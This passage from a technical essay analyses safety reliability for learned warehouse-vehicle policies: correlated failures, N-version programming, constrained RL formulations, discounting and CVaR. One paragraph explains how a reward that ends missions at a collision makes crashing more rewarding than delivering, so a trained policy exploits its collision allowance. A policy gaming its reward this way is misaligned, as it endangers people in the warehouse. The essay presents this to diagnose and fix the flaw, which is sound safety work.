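which is the exponential law that engineers use for components between their early defects and old age. At the owner's limit, a vehicle that drives continuously for a year completes 175,200 missions and has a 0.9% chance of at least one dangerous failure. The model arguably suits a policy better than a relay, because fixed parameters don't age. However, the rate is constant only as an average over the operational profile. In the table above, before the new shifts, about two thirds of the expected failures fell in the 0.1% of missions that ran through a shift change.

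A learned policy only appears to undergo *wear-out*. Its failure rate can rise over the years, much as an old bearing's does, because tyres lose grip, lenses cloud and the owner puts up new racks. But reinstalling an identical policy does not restore the original rate, as replacing the bearing with an identical new one would.

When the failure rate is constant, *mean time between failures* is its reciprocal, or a million hours at the owner's limit. Under the exponential law, 63% of units fail before the mean, so the mean overstates the typical trouble-free life. After a hardware failure, a technician fits a new part, but restarting the vehicle after a policy failure brings back the same policy, possibly in the same situation. If a stack of crates hides people at one junction, the vehicle may fail there twice in an afternoon. While the crates remain, missions are not independent, and the million-hour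 mean cannot be used to predict the next failure.

*Reliability growth* models predict how the failure rate falls as developers repair the faults that testing reveals. Littlewood gives data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Returns diminish because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. In a large set of IBM problem reports from 1984, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years.

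These models usually assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't. Littlewood objects that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. He considers it prudent to treat safety-critical software as a new program after each repair. This advice applies even more strongly to a learned policy, because retraining can change every parameter, while a programmer may edit only a few lines.

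### Why a second copy does not help

Hardware engineers often reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts. This works best when the parts fail independently, as Werling and colleagues assumed for their three pedestrian sensors. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the method's success to physical wear, which causes separate parts to fail at different times. A second computer running the same policy protects the vehicle if the first computer breaks. But two copies of a policy given the same observation issue the same command, even when it is wrong. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Another example is Ariane 5, whose two guidance units shut down for the same reason.

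The copies may receive slightly different observations, which can keep them from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues report on fault-tolerant computers from Tandem, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software. The pairs survived 82% of software failures because the two machines were in slightly different states. Ammann and Knight made small changes to inputs that had caused a program to fail, then ran the program again. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

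Some neural network errors are fragile. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output. Two cameras a few centimeters apart might protect the vehicle from an error like that, but they would not help a policy that has never learned what a kneeling person looks like.

Copying one policy across a fleet also makes failures more likely to happen together, even though the expected number of dangerous failures is the same as if each vehicle had a different but equally good policy. If the policy handles a new design of work jacket badly, every vehicle in the building may have trouble on the same morning. Lohn notes that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against such systemic failures.

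### Two programs developed separately

The obvious remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write $N$ versions of a program. It dates from the 1970s, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap code from language models has revived experiments with it. Eckhardt and Lee showed that versions written independently need not fail independently, although advocates had assumed for years that they would.

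Their argument starts from a population of all the programs that developers might write for a task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them that fail on input $x$, in other words the difficulty of $x$. A program drawn at random fails on a random input with probability $p = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]$, the average difficulty. Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input $x$, the probability that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs it is

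$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Because variance cannot be negative, the probability that both fail together is at least $p^2$, the estimate that assumes independence. The two are equal only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult.

Suppose two warehouse policies can each stop the vehicle, so a collision requires both to miss the person. Suppose also that 1% of missions are hard, and that each policy fails in 10% of the hard missions and none of the others. Each policy then has a failure rate of $p = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-3}$, and treating their failures as independent across all missions gives a joint failure rate of $10^{-6}$. If the failures are independent only within hard missions, both policies fail in a hard mission with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so the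 joint rate is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher. The first estimate is too low because one policy fails only when the mission is hard, and the other's chance of failing is then 10% rather than 0.1%.

Voting among more versions helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. In an example with invented but plausible difficulties, Eckhardt and Lee needed seventeen versions to push the failure probability below $10^{-9}$, whereas five would have been enough under independence. Voting can even be harmful on inputs where more than half of the population of versions fails, because the majority tends to reject the right answer. Adding versions makes this more likely.

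### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million.

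Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates imply only about 127 if failures are independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

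Some of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Programs from different universities failed together, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the result. Knight and Leveson also didn't find a cause in the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

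The experiment has limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. A program also counted as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, although only the launch decision would have mattered in use. Knight and Leveson don't claim that their result extends to other applications or that separate versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report from the same data that sets of three programs using majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some sets were considerably worse than some single programs. The case against assuming independence is very strong, but how much a particular system would benefit from separate versions is uncertain.

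### Separately trained policies

Eckhardt and Lee's model fits learned policies well. Repeating the training procedure with different random numbers in effect draws another policy from a population. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate an input's difficulty, because this requires many independently developed programs. But additional training runs require mostly computing time, so a developer could train fifty policies and count how many fail in each simulated situation.

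All fifty would still share the simulator, the reward and the cost function. Suppose a worker kneels in the vehicle's path in one mission in a million, the simulator contains no kneeling people, and 90% of the policies it produces overlook them. One policy then hits a kneeling worker in $9 \times 10^{-7}$ of missions. Adding a second policy that can also stop the vehicle reduces this only to $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$. A majority vote among three would be worse than a single policy, because at least two of the three would overlook the worker 97% of the time. The developer's count would not show any of this, because it also relies on the simulator.

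Differences in how the policies come about should help more than different random numbers. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalize the model to versions from two different methods A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of joint failure becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)].$$

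The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A camera-based policy and a laser-based one, trained in simulators from different suppliers, might come close to this in poor light. Both could still miss a person hidden from both sensors behind a rack.

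The correlation between trained networks' failures has to be measured. Bansal and colleagues describe correlated and design-level faults as common in learned components and prefer redundancy with different algorithms or sensors, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure joint failures. In the warehouse, two policies that each fail in $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of missions would meet the owner's limit if they failed independently, since both would fail in $4 \times 10^{-8}$ of missions. If the second fails in just a tenth of the missions in which the first does, both fail in $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of missions, which is 400 times the limit.

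## Which training constraints express a reliability requirement?

A training algorithm could in principle accept only policies whose probability of a dangerous failure per mission, $p(\pi)$, stays below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Most algorithms instead limit the average of some cost. Depending on what the cost counts and how the algorithm adds it up, this limit can be equivalent to the owner's requirement, far too strict, or so loose that it allows a policy that hits somebody on every delivery.

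### The constrained Markov decision process

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), every step $t$ of a mission produces a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\right] \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $T$ the last step, $d$ the limit and $\gamma_c$ a discount factor for costs. The total cost has the same form as the total reward, so an algorithm can handle both by the same methods. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for the CMDP's popularity.

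A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe. An engineer who would tolerate a brush at 0.2 m/s more often than a collision at 2 m/s can give each a separate cost and limit.

### Seven ways to write the limit

Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint. In the table below, $U$ is a set of unsafe states, such as those with the vehicle on a pedestrian walkway, and $\delta$ is a tolerated probability.

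| Constraint | Condition | What it means for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t] \le d$ | Averaged over missions, the cost adds up to at most $d$ |
| Unsafe-state count | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)] \le d$ | Without discounting, it spends at most $d$ steps per mission on the walkway, on average |
| Joint chance constraint | $P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | It enters the walkway at all on at most a fraction $\delta$ of missions |
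| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | At each tenth of a second, the cost averaged over missions stays within that step's limit |
| Total cost with probability one | $P(\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t \le d) = 1$ | No mission exceeds its budget |
| Fixed limit at each step with probability one | $P(c_t \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ | It never exceeds, say, 2 m/s |
| Changing limit at each step with probability one | $P(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | It never exceeds the speed limit in force at that moment |

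The joint chance constraint is the closest match to the owner's requirement. If $U$ contains every state in which the policy has caused a dangerous failure, and $\delta$ is $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the constraint limits $p(\pi)$, the share of missions with at least one dangerous failure. A failure rate would count every failure in a mission, but this difference disappears if the vehicle goes out of service after the first.

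The joint chance constraint is also one of the least used. The survey lists more than twenty methods for the expected total cost and only four for joint chance constraints. Most algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, which describes how a quantity changes with the policy's parameters, and the gradient of the probability in a joint chance constraint was not readily available. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) improved their earlier formula for this gradient in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended another method to constraints on whole missions, including joint chance constraints, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

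Wachi and colleagues also argue that a limit on expected total cost is a special case of limits at each step. Their method starts with the whole budget, subtracts costs as they arise, and requires each step's expected cost to stay within the remainder. This is correct for any single policy, but the remainder depends on the costs that policy has already incurred, so an engineer cannot set the step limits in advance. Splitting the owner's figure evenly again gives $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ per decision. That guarantees the total, but it also excludes a policy that takes ten times this risk at one crossing and almost none elsewhere. Tracking the remainder works better for a budget that every mission must keep, provided the policy can observe how much remains.

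### Counting violations

A limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of having any. Let $N$ be the number of steps that a mission spends on the walkway. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(N \ge 1)$ is 1 for a mission with any violation and 0 for the others, so it never exceeds $N$. Taking averages on both sides gives

$$P(\text{any violation}) = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(N \ge 1)] \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

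Wachi and colleagues reach the same bound by adding up the probabilities of a violation at each step, a sum that counts some missions more than once. A policy with an expected count of at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ therefore meets the owner's limit. To see how much stricter the count is, split it into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The second factor is the average number of violating steps in missions with at least one violation. If the mission ends at the first violation, this factor is 1 and the bound is exact. If the vehicle typically stays on the walkway for 50 steps (five seconds), the count is 50 times the probability. The same limit then permits the vehicle to enter the walkway on only one mission in a billion.

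The count also wrongly rewards speeding up among pedestrians. Crossing five metres of walkway takes 50 steps at 1 m/s and 25 at 2 m/s, so a policy can halve its count by doubling its speed, without entering the walkway any less often.

The extra strictness reduces performance by an amount that depends on the task. In the experiments of *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020), limiting the bound produced policies considerably safer than required. Chen and colleagues show that, if the policy class is flexible enough, the reward lost is at most $\lambda \delta T/(T+1)$, where $\lambda$ is the reward gained per unit when the constraint is loosened slightly. Even with $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-8}$, the loss may not be negligible, because $\lambda$ depends on $\delta$ and may be very large when the limit is hard to meet.

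A designer can avoid the problem by counting only the first violation. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a failure state that the system never leaves, and *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) applies a similar idea to learned cost predictions, which then cannot exceed the cost of one violation. If missions have to continue after a violation, adding one bit to the state to record whether a violation has happened is enough, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues explain in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026). With this bit and no discounting, a CMDP can express the owner's limit exactly, although the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent in general, as Mestres and colleagues point out.

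Ending a mission when the robot collides can make crashing more rewarding than delivering. With the reward suggested at the outset, +10 for a pallet and −0.01 for every tenth of a second, a three-minute delivery earns −8, while a mission that ends in a collision after one second earns −0.1. The algorithm can therefore increase its reward by using up its allowance of collisions. Schmid and colleagues show this with a simulated delivery robot that has to reach its target safely in 60% of runs. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes gives up because doing so saves energy. They propose optimising only the cost of the safe runs, which reduced the average energy cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. At the owner's limit, a policy could gain almost nothing by crashing, but it would still make sense to fix the reward.

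### Many small costs or a few large ones

Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for each step the vehicle spends within half a metre of a person and 2,500 for hitting someone. The constraint limits the average total penalty to 25 per mission. One policy passes too close for 25 steps on every mission. Another almost always keeps its distance but hits someone on one mission in a hundred. Both average 25 and satisfy the constraint, although at 20 missions an hour the second policy hits a person about once every five hours.

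A joint chance constraint on incurring any cost at all would make matters worse. It would favor the policy that hits people, which incurs a cost on 1% of missions, over the other policy, which incurs a cost on all of them. The designer first has to choose the event whose probability is constrained. If that event is hitting a person, the constraint favors the safer policy.

A constraint can also keep the 25 units as a budget and limit the probability of exceeding it, as in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026). The cautious but annoying policy never exceeds the budget. The other policy exceeds it on 1% of missions, 200,000 times as often as a $\delta$ of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ would permit. Whether a mission will exceed its budget depends on what it has spent so far, so the policy may need some record of the mission as well as the current state. Another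 option is to limit the conditional value at risk.

Costs can also cancel if a designer measures them relative to a threshold, because safe steps then have negative values that can offset unsafe steps later in the mission. In the warehouse, careful driving in ten aisles could offset a near miss in the eleventh. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) avoids this by counting only the excess over the threshold.

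### Discounting

Many CMDPs discount costs in the same way as rewards. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a collision at the end of a three-minute mission has the weight

$$0.99^{1800} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}.$$

A policy that hit somebody on the last step of every delivery would have an expected discounted cost of $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$, which is below the owner's limit of $d = 5 \times 10^{-8}$. A policy that had its collision at any point in the last twelve seconds, when the vehicle pulls up to the people waiting for the pallet, would also satisfy the limit.

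The expected discounted cost of a mission can be interpreted as its expected undiscounted cost if the mission stops after each step with probability $1 - \gamma_c$. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the shortened mission lasts 100 steps on average, so the constraint describes about ten seconds of driving. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this interpretation to the probability of reaching a target safely. The discounted value is positive exactly when the undiscounted probability is. It therefore shows whether safe arrival is possible, but a reliability requirement depends on how probable safe arrival is.

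The cost can have a different discount factor from the reward, and choosing a suitable one is much better than tightening the limit until even the latest collision counts in full. With $\gamma_c = 0.9999$, a collision on the last step keeps 84% of its weight, and for missions of limited length the designer can set $\gamma_c$ to 1. Tightening the limit in the example would mean lowering $d$ to about $7 \times 10^{-16}$, which would force the policy to be extremely careful during the first minute.

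### Averages over starting states

The expectation in a CMDP also averages over the states in which missions begin. Suppose one mission in a thousand starts from a loading bay behind a blind corner, where the policy fails with probability $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and missions that start elsewhere fail with probability $10^{-9}$. The average failure probability is $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$, which is within the limit. But missions from that bay fail 800 times as often as the limit permits, and the same few people may be exposed to that risk every day.

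Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call such averages unacceptable for safety-critical tasks, because a particular starting state may still be unsafe. They apply the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy could meet it. Their example of a state where no policy could is a car already too close to an obstacle, or moving too fast, to brake in time. The warehouse vehicle cannot stop in time either if it starts at 2 m/s with a person one metre ahead. The engineer has to prevent such starts, because training cannot make them safe.

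The objection is only partly fair, because the owner's requirement is also an average. If missions start from each bay as often in training as in use, the constraint and the requirement average over the same distribution of starts, and both include the blind corner. The average doesn't show the risk to the person most exposed to the hazard. A limit for each starting state comes closer to protecting that person. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check such a limit after training. They calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps for whole regions of starting states, and report which regions stay below a threshold. Their method needs a model of the physical system, and they tested it on two small benchmarks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

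The best policy for a CMDP may act at random, so the policy itself can also spread risk unevenly across missions. For example, a vehicle might have a fast way of driving that causes a dangerous failure on one mission in 100,000, and a slow one that practically never does. Driving fast on one mission in 200, chosen at random, gives an average failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which satisfies both the CMDP and the joint chance constraint. Schmid and colleagues give a small example with a joint chance constraint in which the only optimal policy is to toss a coin between a safer action and one that always fails. A safety engineer would probably refuse to let a vehicle take 200 times the tolerated risk on randomly chosen missions, and would have to rule this out separately, for instance by requiring a deterministic policy.

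### Limits that must never be broken

A constraint that must hold with probability one allows no failures. Kushwaha and colleagues give three examples: a robot's motor torque stays below its maximum, a car keeps a minimum distance, and a drone stays within an altitude corridor. Engineers have long used such limits, setting them well short of the point where harm begins so that ordinary variation in loads, materials and measurements does not cause harm.

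For the warehouse, such a limit might be a minimum distance to people when the vehicle is at full speed. The vehicle needs 2.1 seconds and 2.2 metres to stop, including one decision step of delay. If people walk towards it at no more than 1.6 m/s, they cover at most another 3.36 metres in that time. The total is 5.56 metres, so a limit of 6 metres leaves 44 centimetres for errors in the measured distance.

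The guarantee depends on two assumptions, one of which is that disturbances are bounded. The calculation is no longer valid if someone might run instead of walk, or if the floor might be wet. If disturbances are unbounded, every policy may have some chance of breaking the limit, in which case none qualifies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) calls it impractical to keep every state safe in a highly uncertain environment, and instead limits the probability of leaving the safe states over a window of future steps.

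The other assumption is a known safe set, meaning the states from which the policy can always stay safe. If a person can appear one metre ahead at the end of a rack, the vehicle must slow to about 0.4 m/s before it gets there, so full speed near a rack end lies outside the set even when the aisle is empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes that every state has at least one safe action, which the algorithm does not know in advance, and states that some violations are unavoidable while it learns. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, but its analysis covers only finite environments in which each action has one fixed result.

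Under a probability-one constraint, the vehicle can therefore still fail when the assumptions behind the constraint don't hold. Even if the policy always respects the 6-metre limit, the owner still has to show that people running, wet floors and worn brakes together cause a dangerous failure on fewer than one mission in 20 million. That may be much easier than showing the same for a neural network, because the owner can observe how fast people move and measure how well the brakes work. A separate controller can also enforce such a limit while the vehicle drives.

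### Damage that cannot be undone

Some violations are reversible. Schmid and colleagues mention an overheated building, which can cool down again. Per-mission limits do not distinguish such violations from irreversible ones like a crash. In most simulators, the vehicle reappears undamaged at its starting point after every collision.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and its expected lifetime total is only about 8,900 points. A robot that always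 takes the safe route passes that total after 112 trips.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn irreversibility into a constraint. They require that, if someone recalls the system at a random time, it can still return to its home state $s_0$ with at least a chosen probability $\rho$. In simplified notation,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_\tau \text{ using } \pi_r)\right] \ge \rho,$$

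where $\tau$ is the time of recall, $s_\tau$ the state the system is in by then, and $\pi_r$ a return policy. The expectation also covers uncertainty about the environment, such as a slope that may turn out to be too steep.

A definition of safety has to require a single return policy that works across the versions of the environment that might be true. It is not enough for each version to have some way back. A vehicle that drives into an aisle knowing that one of two exits is passable, but not which, may choose the wrong one. A list of safe states and actions is not enough either, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next.

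Even deciding whether a policy with the required property exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km piece of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. An explorer without the constraint soon got stuck in one. It scored 3,214 on their measure of how much uncertainty about the terrain it had removed, compared with 7,680 for a rover with a required return probability of 0.98 and 35,975 for one with 0.70. The constraint made exploration more productive because a trapped rover learns very little.

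Returnability resembles the fail-safe principle, since both require a harmless condition within reach. It does not necessarily cover harm on the way, because a vehicle that runs over somebody's foot can still drive home. A designer could define the home state to include everyone being uninjured, so that no policy could return after an injury, but a dented rack might then count as irreversible too. Requiring a return probability of 0.98 also still allows a 2% risk of never coming back, which is 400,000 times the owner's limit per mission.

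### Matching requirements to constraints

For most of the owner's requirements there is a constraint of nearly the right form, and the designer has to deal with the remaining gap in some other way:

| Engineering requirement | Nearest training constraint | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| At most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per mission | Joint chance constraint, or an undiscounted CMDP that charges 1 for the first failure | It applies to the missions in training, which may differ from those in use |
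| At most $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour | The same limit per mission | A policy that halves delivery times doubles the missions per hour, and with them the hourly rate |
| Separate limits for different severities | A CMDP with one cost and one limit per severity | A cost of 1 per accident ignores how many people it injures |
| Limited time in a hazardous area | Unsafe-state count | Speeding through the area lowers the count |
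| Limited risk to the most exposed person | A separate limit for each starting state | Some states are unsafe under any policy, and one person may meet several vehicles |
| Fixed limit with a safety margin | Limit at each step with probability one | It holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed bounds |
| A harmless condition always within reach | Returnability | It need not cover harm done before the return |
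| Rigorous development for a safety integrity level | None | It concerns how people build and check the policy, which no cost can record |

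## What does risk-aversion add?

A limit on expected cost treats one mission that costs 10 as being as bad as ten missions that cost 1 each. A risk-averse designer counts the single high-cost mission as worse. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates this attitude with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with 5% probability, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people choose the certain 50. In the warehouse, a risk-averse designer would accept a slightly higher average cost to get fewer very bad missions. Whether this makes dangerous failures rarer depends mostly on what the cost measures.

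### Five measures of a mission's cost

A *risk measure* turns the whole distribution of a mission's total cost $Z$ into one number, and a lower number means less risk. Suppose policy A scrapes a rack on 10% of missions, at a cost of 1, and policy B knocks over a pallet on 1% of missions, at a cost of 10. Both have an expected cost of 0.1. Five common measures give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
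|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus variance, $\beta = 1$ | $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Exponential utility, $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma Z}]$ | 0.13 | 1.81 |
| Worst case | $\max Z$ | 1 | 10 |
| Value at risk (VaR), $\alpha = 5\%$ | smallest $z$ with $P(Z > z) \le \alpha$ | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), $\alpha = 5\%$ | $\min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(Z - w, 0)] \right\}$ | 1 | 2 |

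Variance as a risk measure comes from finance, where investors dislike any fluctuation in returns. It suits safety less well, because an unusually good mission raises the variance just as an unusually bad one does. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this sum would choose the second.

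Howard and Matheson brought exponential utility into sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). For small $\gamma$ the measure is close to $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, but how small $\gamma$ must be depends on the size of the costs. For policy B the approximation gives 0.35 instead of 1.81, because $\gamma$ times a cost of 10 is 5. The measure is popular because it is easy to compute with. Since $e^{\gamma(x+y)} = e^{\gamma x} e^{\gamma y}$, the cost so far multiplies the exponential of every possible future cost by the same factor and doesn't affect which action is best next.

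VaR is the cost that a mission exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. It is 0 for policy B because 99% of missions cost nothing, and it would still be 0 if the other 1% cost far more, for example because the pallet fell on somebody. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of missions. For policy B, the worst 5% are the 1% that cost 10 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their average cost is 2. The $w$ in the formula marks where the worst fraction begins.

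### When every collision is in the tail

Whether CVaR distinguishes the two policies depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, policy A has a CVaR of 1 and policy B has a CVaR of 10. At $\alpha = 20\%$, both have a CVaR of 0.5, because the worst 20% of missions includes every mission with any cost, so CVaR averages the same total cost over the same number of missions for both policies.

This holds in general. If $Z$ is never negative and costs arise on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of missions, then

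$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\alpha}.$$

To prove this, we set $w = 0$ in the formula for CVaR, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]/\alpha$, and show that no other $w$ gives less. A positive $w$ lowers $\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-w,0)]$ by at most $w\,P(Z>0) \le w\alpha$. Dividing by $\alpha$ makes this reduction at most $w$, and the first term of the formula adds $w$ back. A negative value $w = -v$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]/\alpha + v(1/\alpha - 1)$, which is at least $\mathbb{E}[Z]/\alpha$ because $\alpha \le 1$.

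CVaR therefore ranks such policies as the mean does. If the vehicle has a collision on $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of missions, at a cost of 1, its CVaR at 5% is $10^{-6}$, and limiting CVaR to $10^{-6}$ is the same as limiting the mean to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The two rankings still agree when collisions are graded by severity. For example, per 100 million missions, a policy that causes four bruises at a cost of 1 each has the same CVaR as one that causes one broken leg at a cost of 4.

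With a yes/no cost, a smaller $\alpha$ doesn't help, because CVaR is $p/\alpha$ when the collision probability $p$ is below $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise. Switching to another risk measure doesn't help either, because $p$ determines the whole distribution of a yes/no cost, so any measure of that distribution is a function of $p$. With graded severity, a CVaR at an $\alpha$ below $5 \times 10^{-8}$ would distinguish bruises from broken legs, but the designer would have to estimate the average harm in the worst few missions out of a hundred million. Majumdar and Pavone themselves consider chance constraints suitable for yes/no events such as collisions.

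CVaR is much more useful for graded precursors of a collision, such as how close the vehicle comes to people. Let the cost be the distance, in metres, by which the vehicle intrudes into a one-metre zone around a person. Under one policy, the vehicle comes as close as 0.8 metres on 20% of missions. Under another, it comes as close as 0.2 metres on 5% of missions. Both policies have a mean cost of 0.04, but their CVaRs at 5% are 0.2 and 0.8. The 5% tail of a thousand missions contains 50 missions, so the designer can estimate these figures quickly.

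The weakness is that close approaches and collisions may have different causes. A policy that keeps well away from everyone it detects has an excellent CVaR, but may still drive into a kneeling worker it doesn't recognise as a person.

### CVaR as a safety factor

CVaR also has a second formula, known as its dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

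The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights to make the mean as high as possible, but cannot make any outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. When $\alpha$ is 5%, this limit is 20. For policy B, the adversary raises the share of missions with a toppled pallet from 1% to 20%, which gives a mean of 2. For policy A, a factor of 10 is enough to make a scrape happen in every mission.

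In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extend this to errors in a model of how the system behaves from step to step. Their adversary may change the probability of every transition, as long as the changes along any one mission multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. They prove that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the adversary can spread the factor of 20 evenly over 1,800 decisions, which raises each probability by only 0.17%, or use it all at the moment when somebody steps into the aisle. Minimising CVaR at 5% therefore protects against a simulator in which people step out 20 times too rarely, provided that this is its only error. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret exponential utility similarly, with a penalty for changing the probabilities instead of a fixed cap.

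For rare collisions, this protection is an ordinary safety factor. An owner who wants at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions per mission, even if the simulator understates them by a factor of 20, has to limit the CVaR at 5% to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. By the formula for rare costs, this means a collision probability of at most $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ in the simulator. This margin would have covered the staggered shifts in the earlier example, which raised the failure rate about sevenfold. But the engineer can get the same margin by dividing the limit on collision probability by 20. Neither method covers a situation that is missing from the simulator, because its simulated probability is zero and multiplying that by 20 still gives zero.

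### Buffered failure probability

*On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) describes a structure's performance by a number $g$ that is positive when the structure fails. The ordinary failure probability does not distinguish $g = 0.01$, perhaps a crack slightly wider than permitted, from $g = 100$, which may be a catastrophe.

In their example, a structure carries a load of 100, and two designs both have an average strength of 150 and a failure probability of $4.29 \times 10^{-4}$. The first design's strength never falls below 98.4, so the load exceeds it by at most 1.6. The second design's strength is normally distributed, and the load exceeds it by more than 2 with probability $2.63 \times 10^{-4}$.

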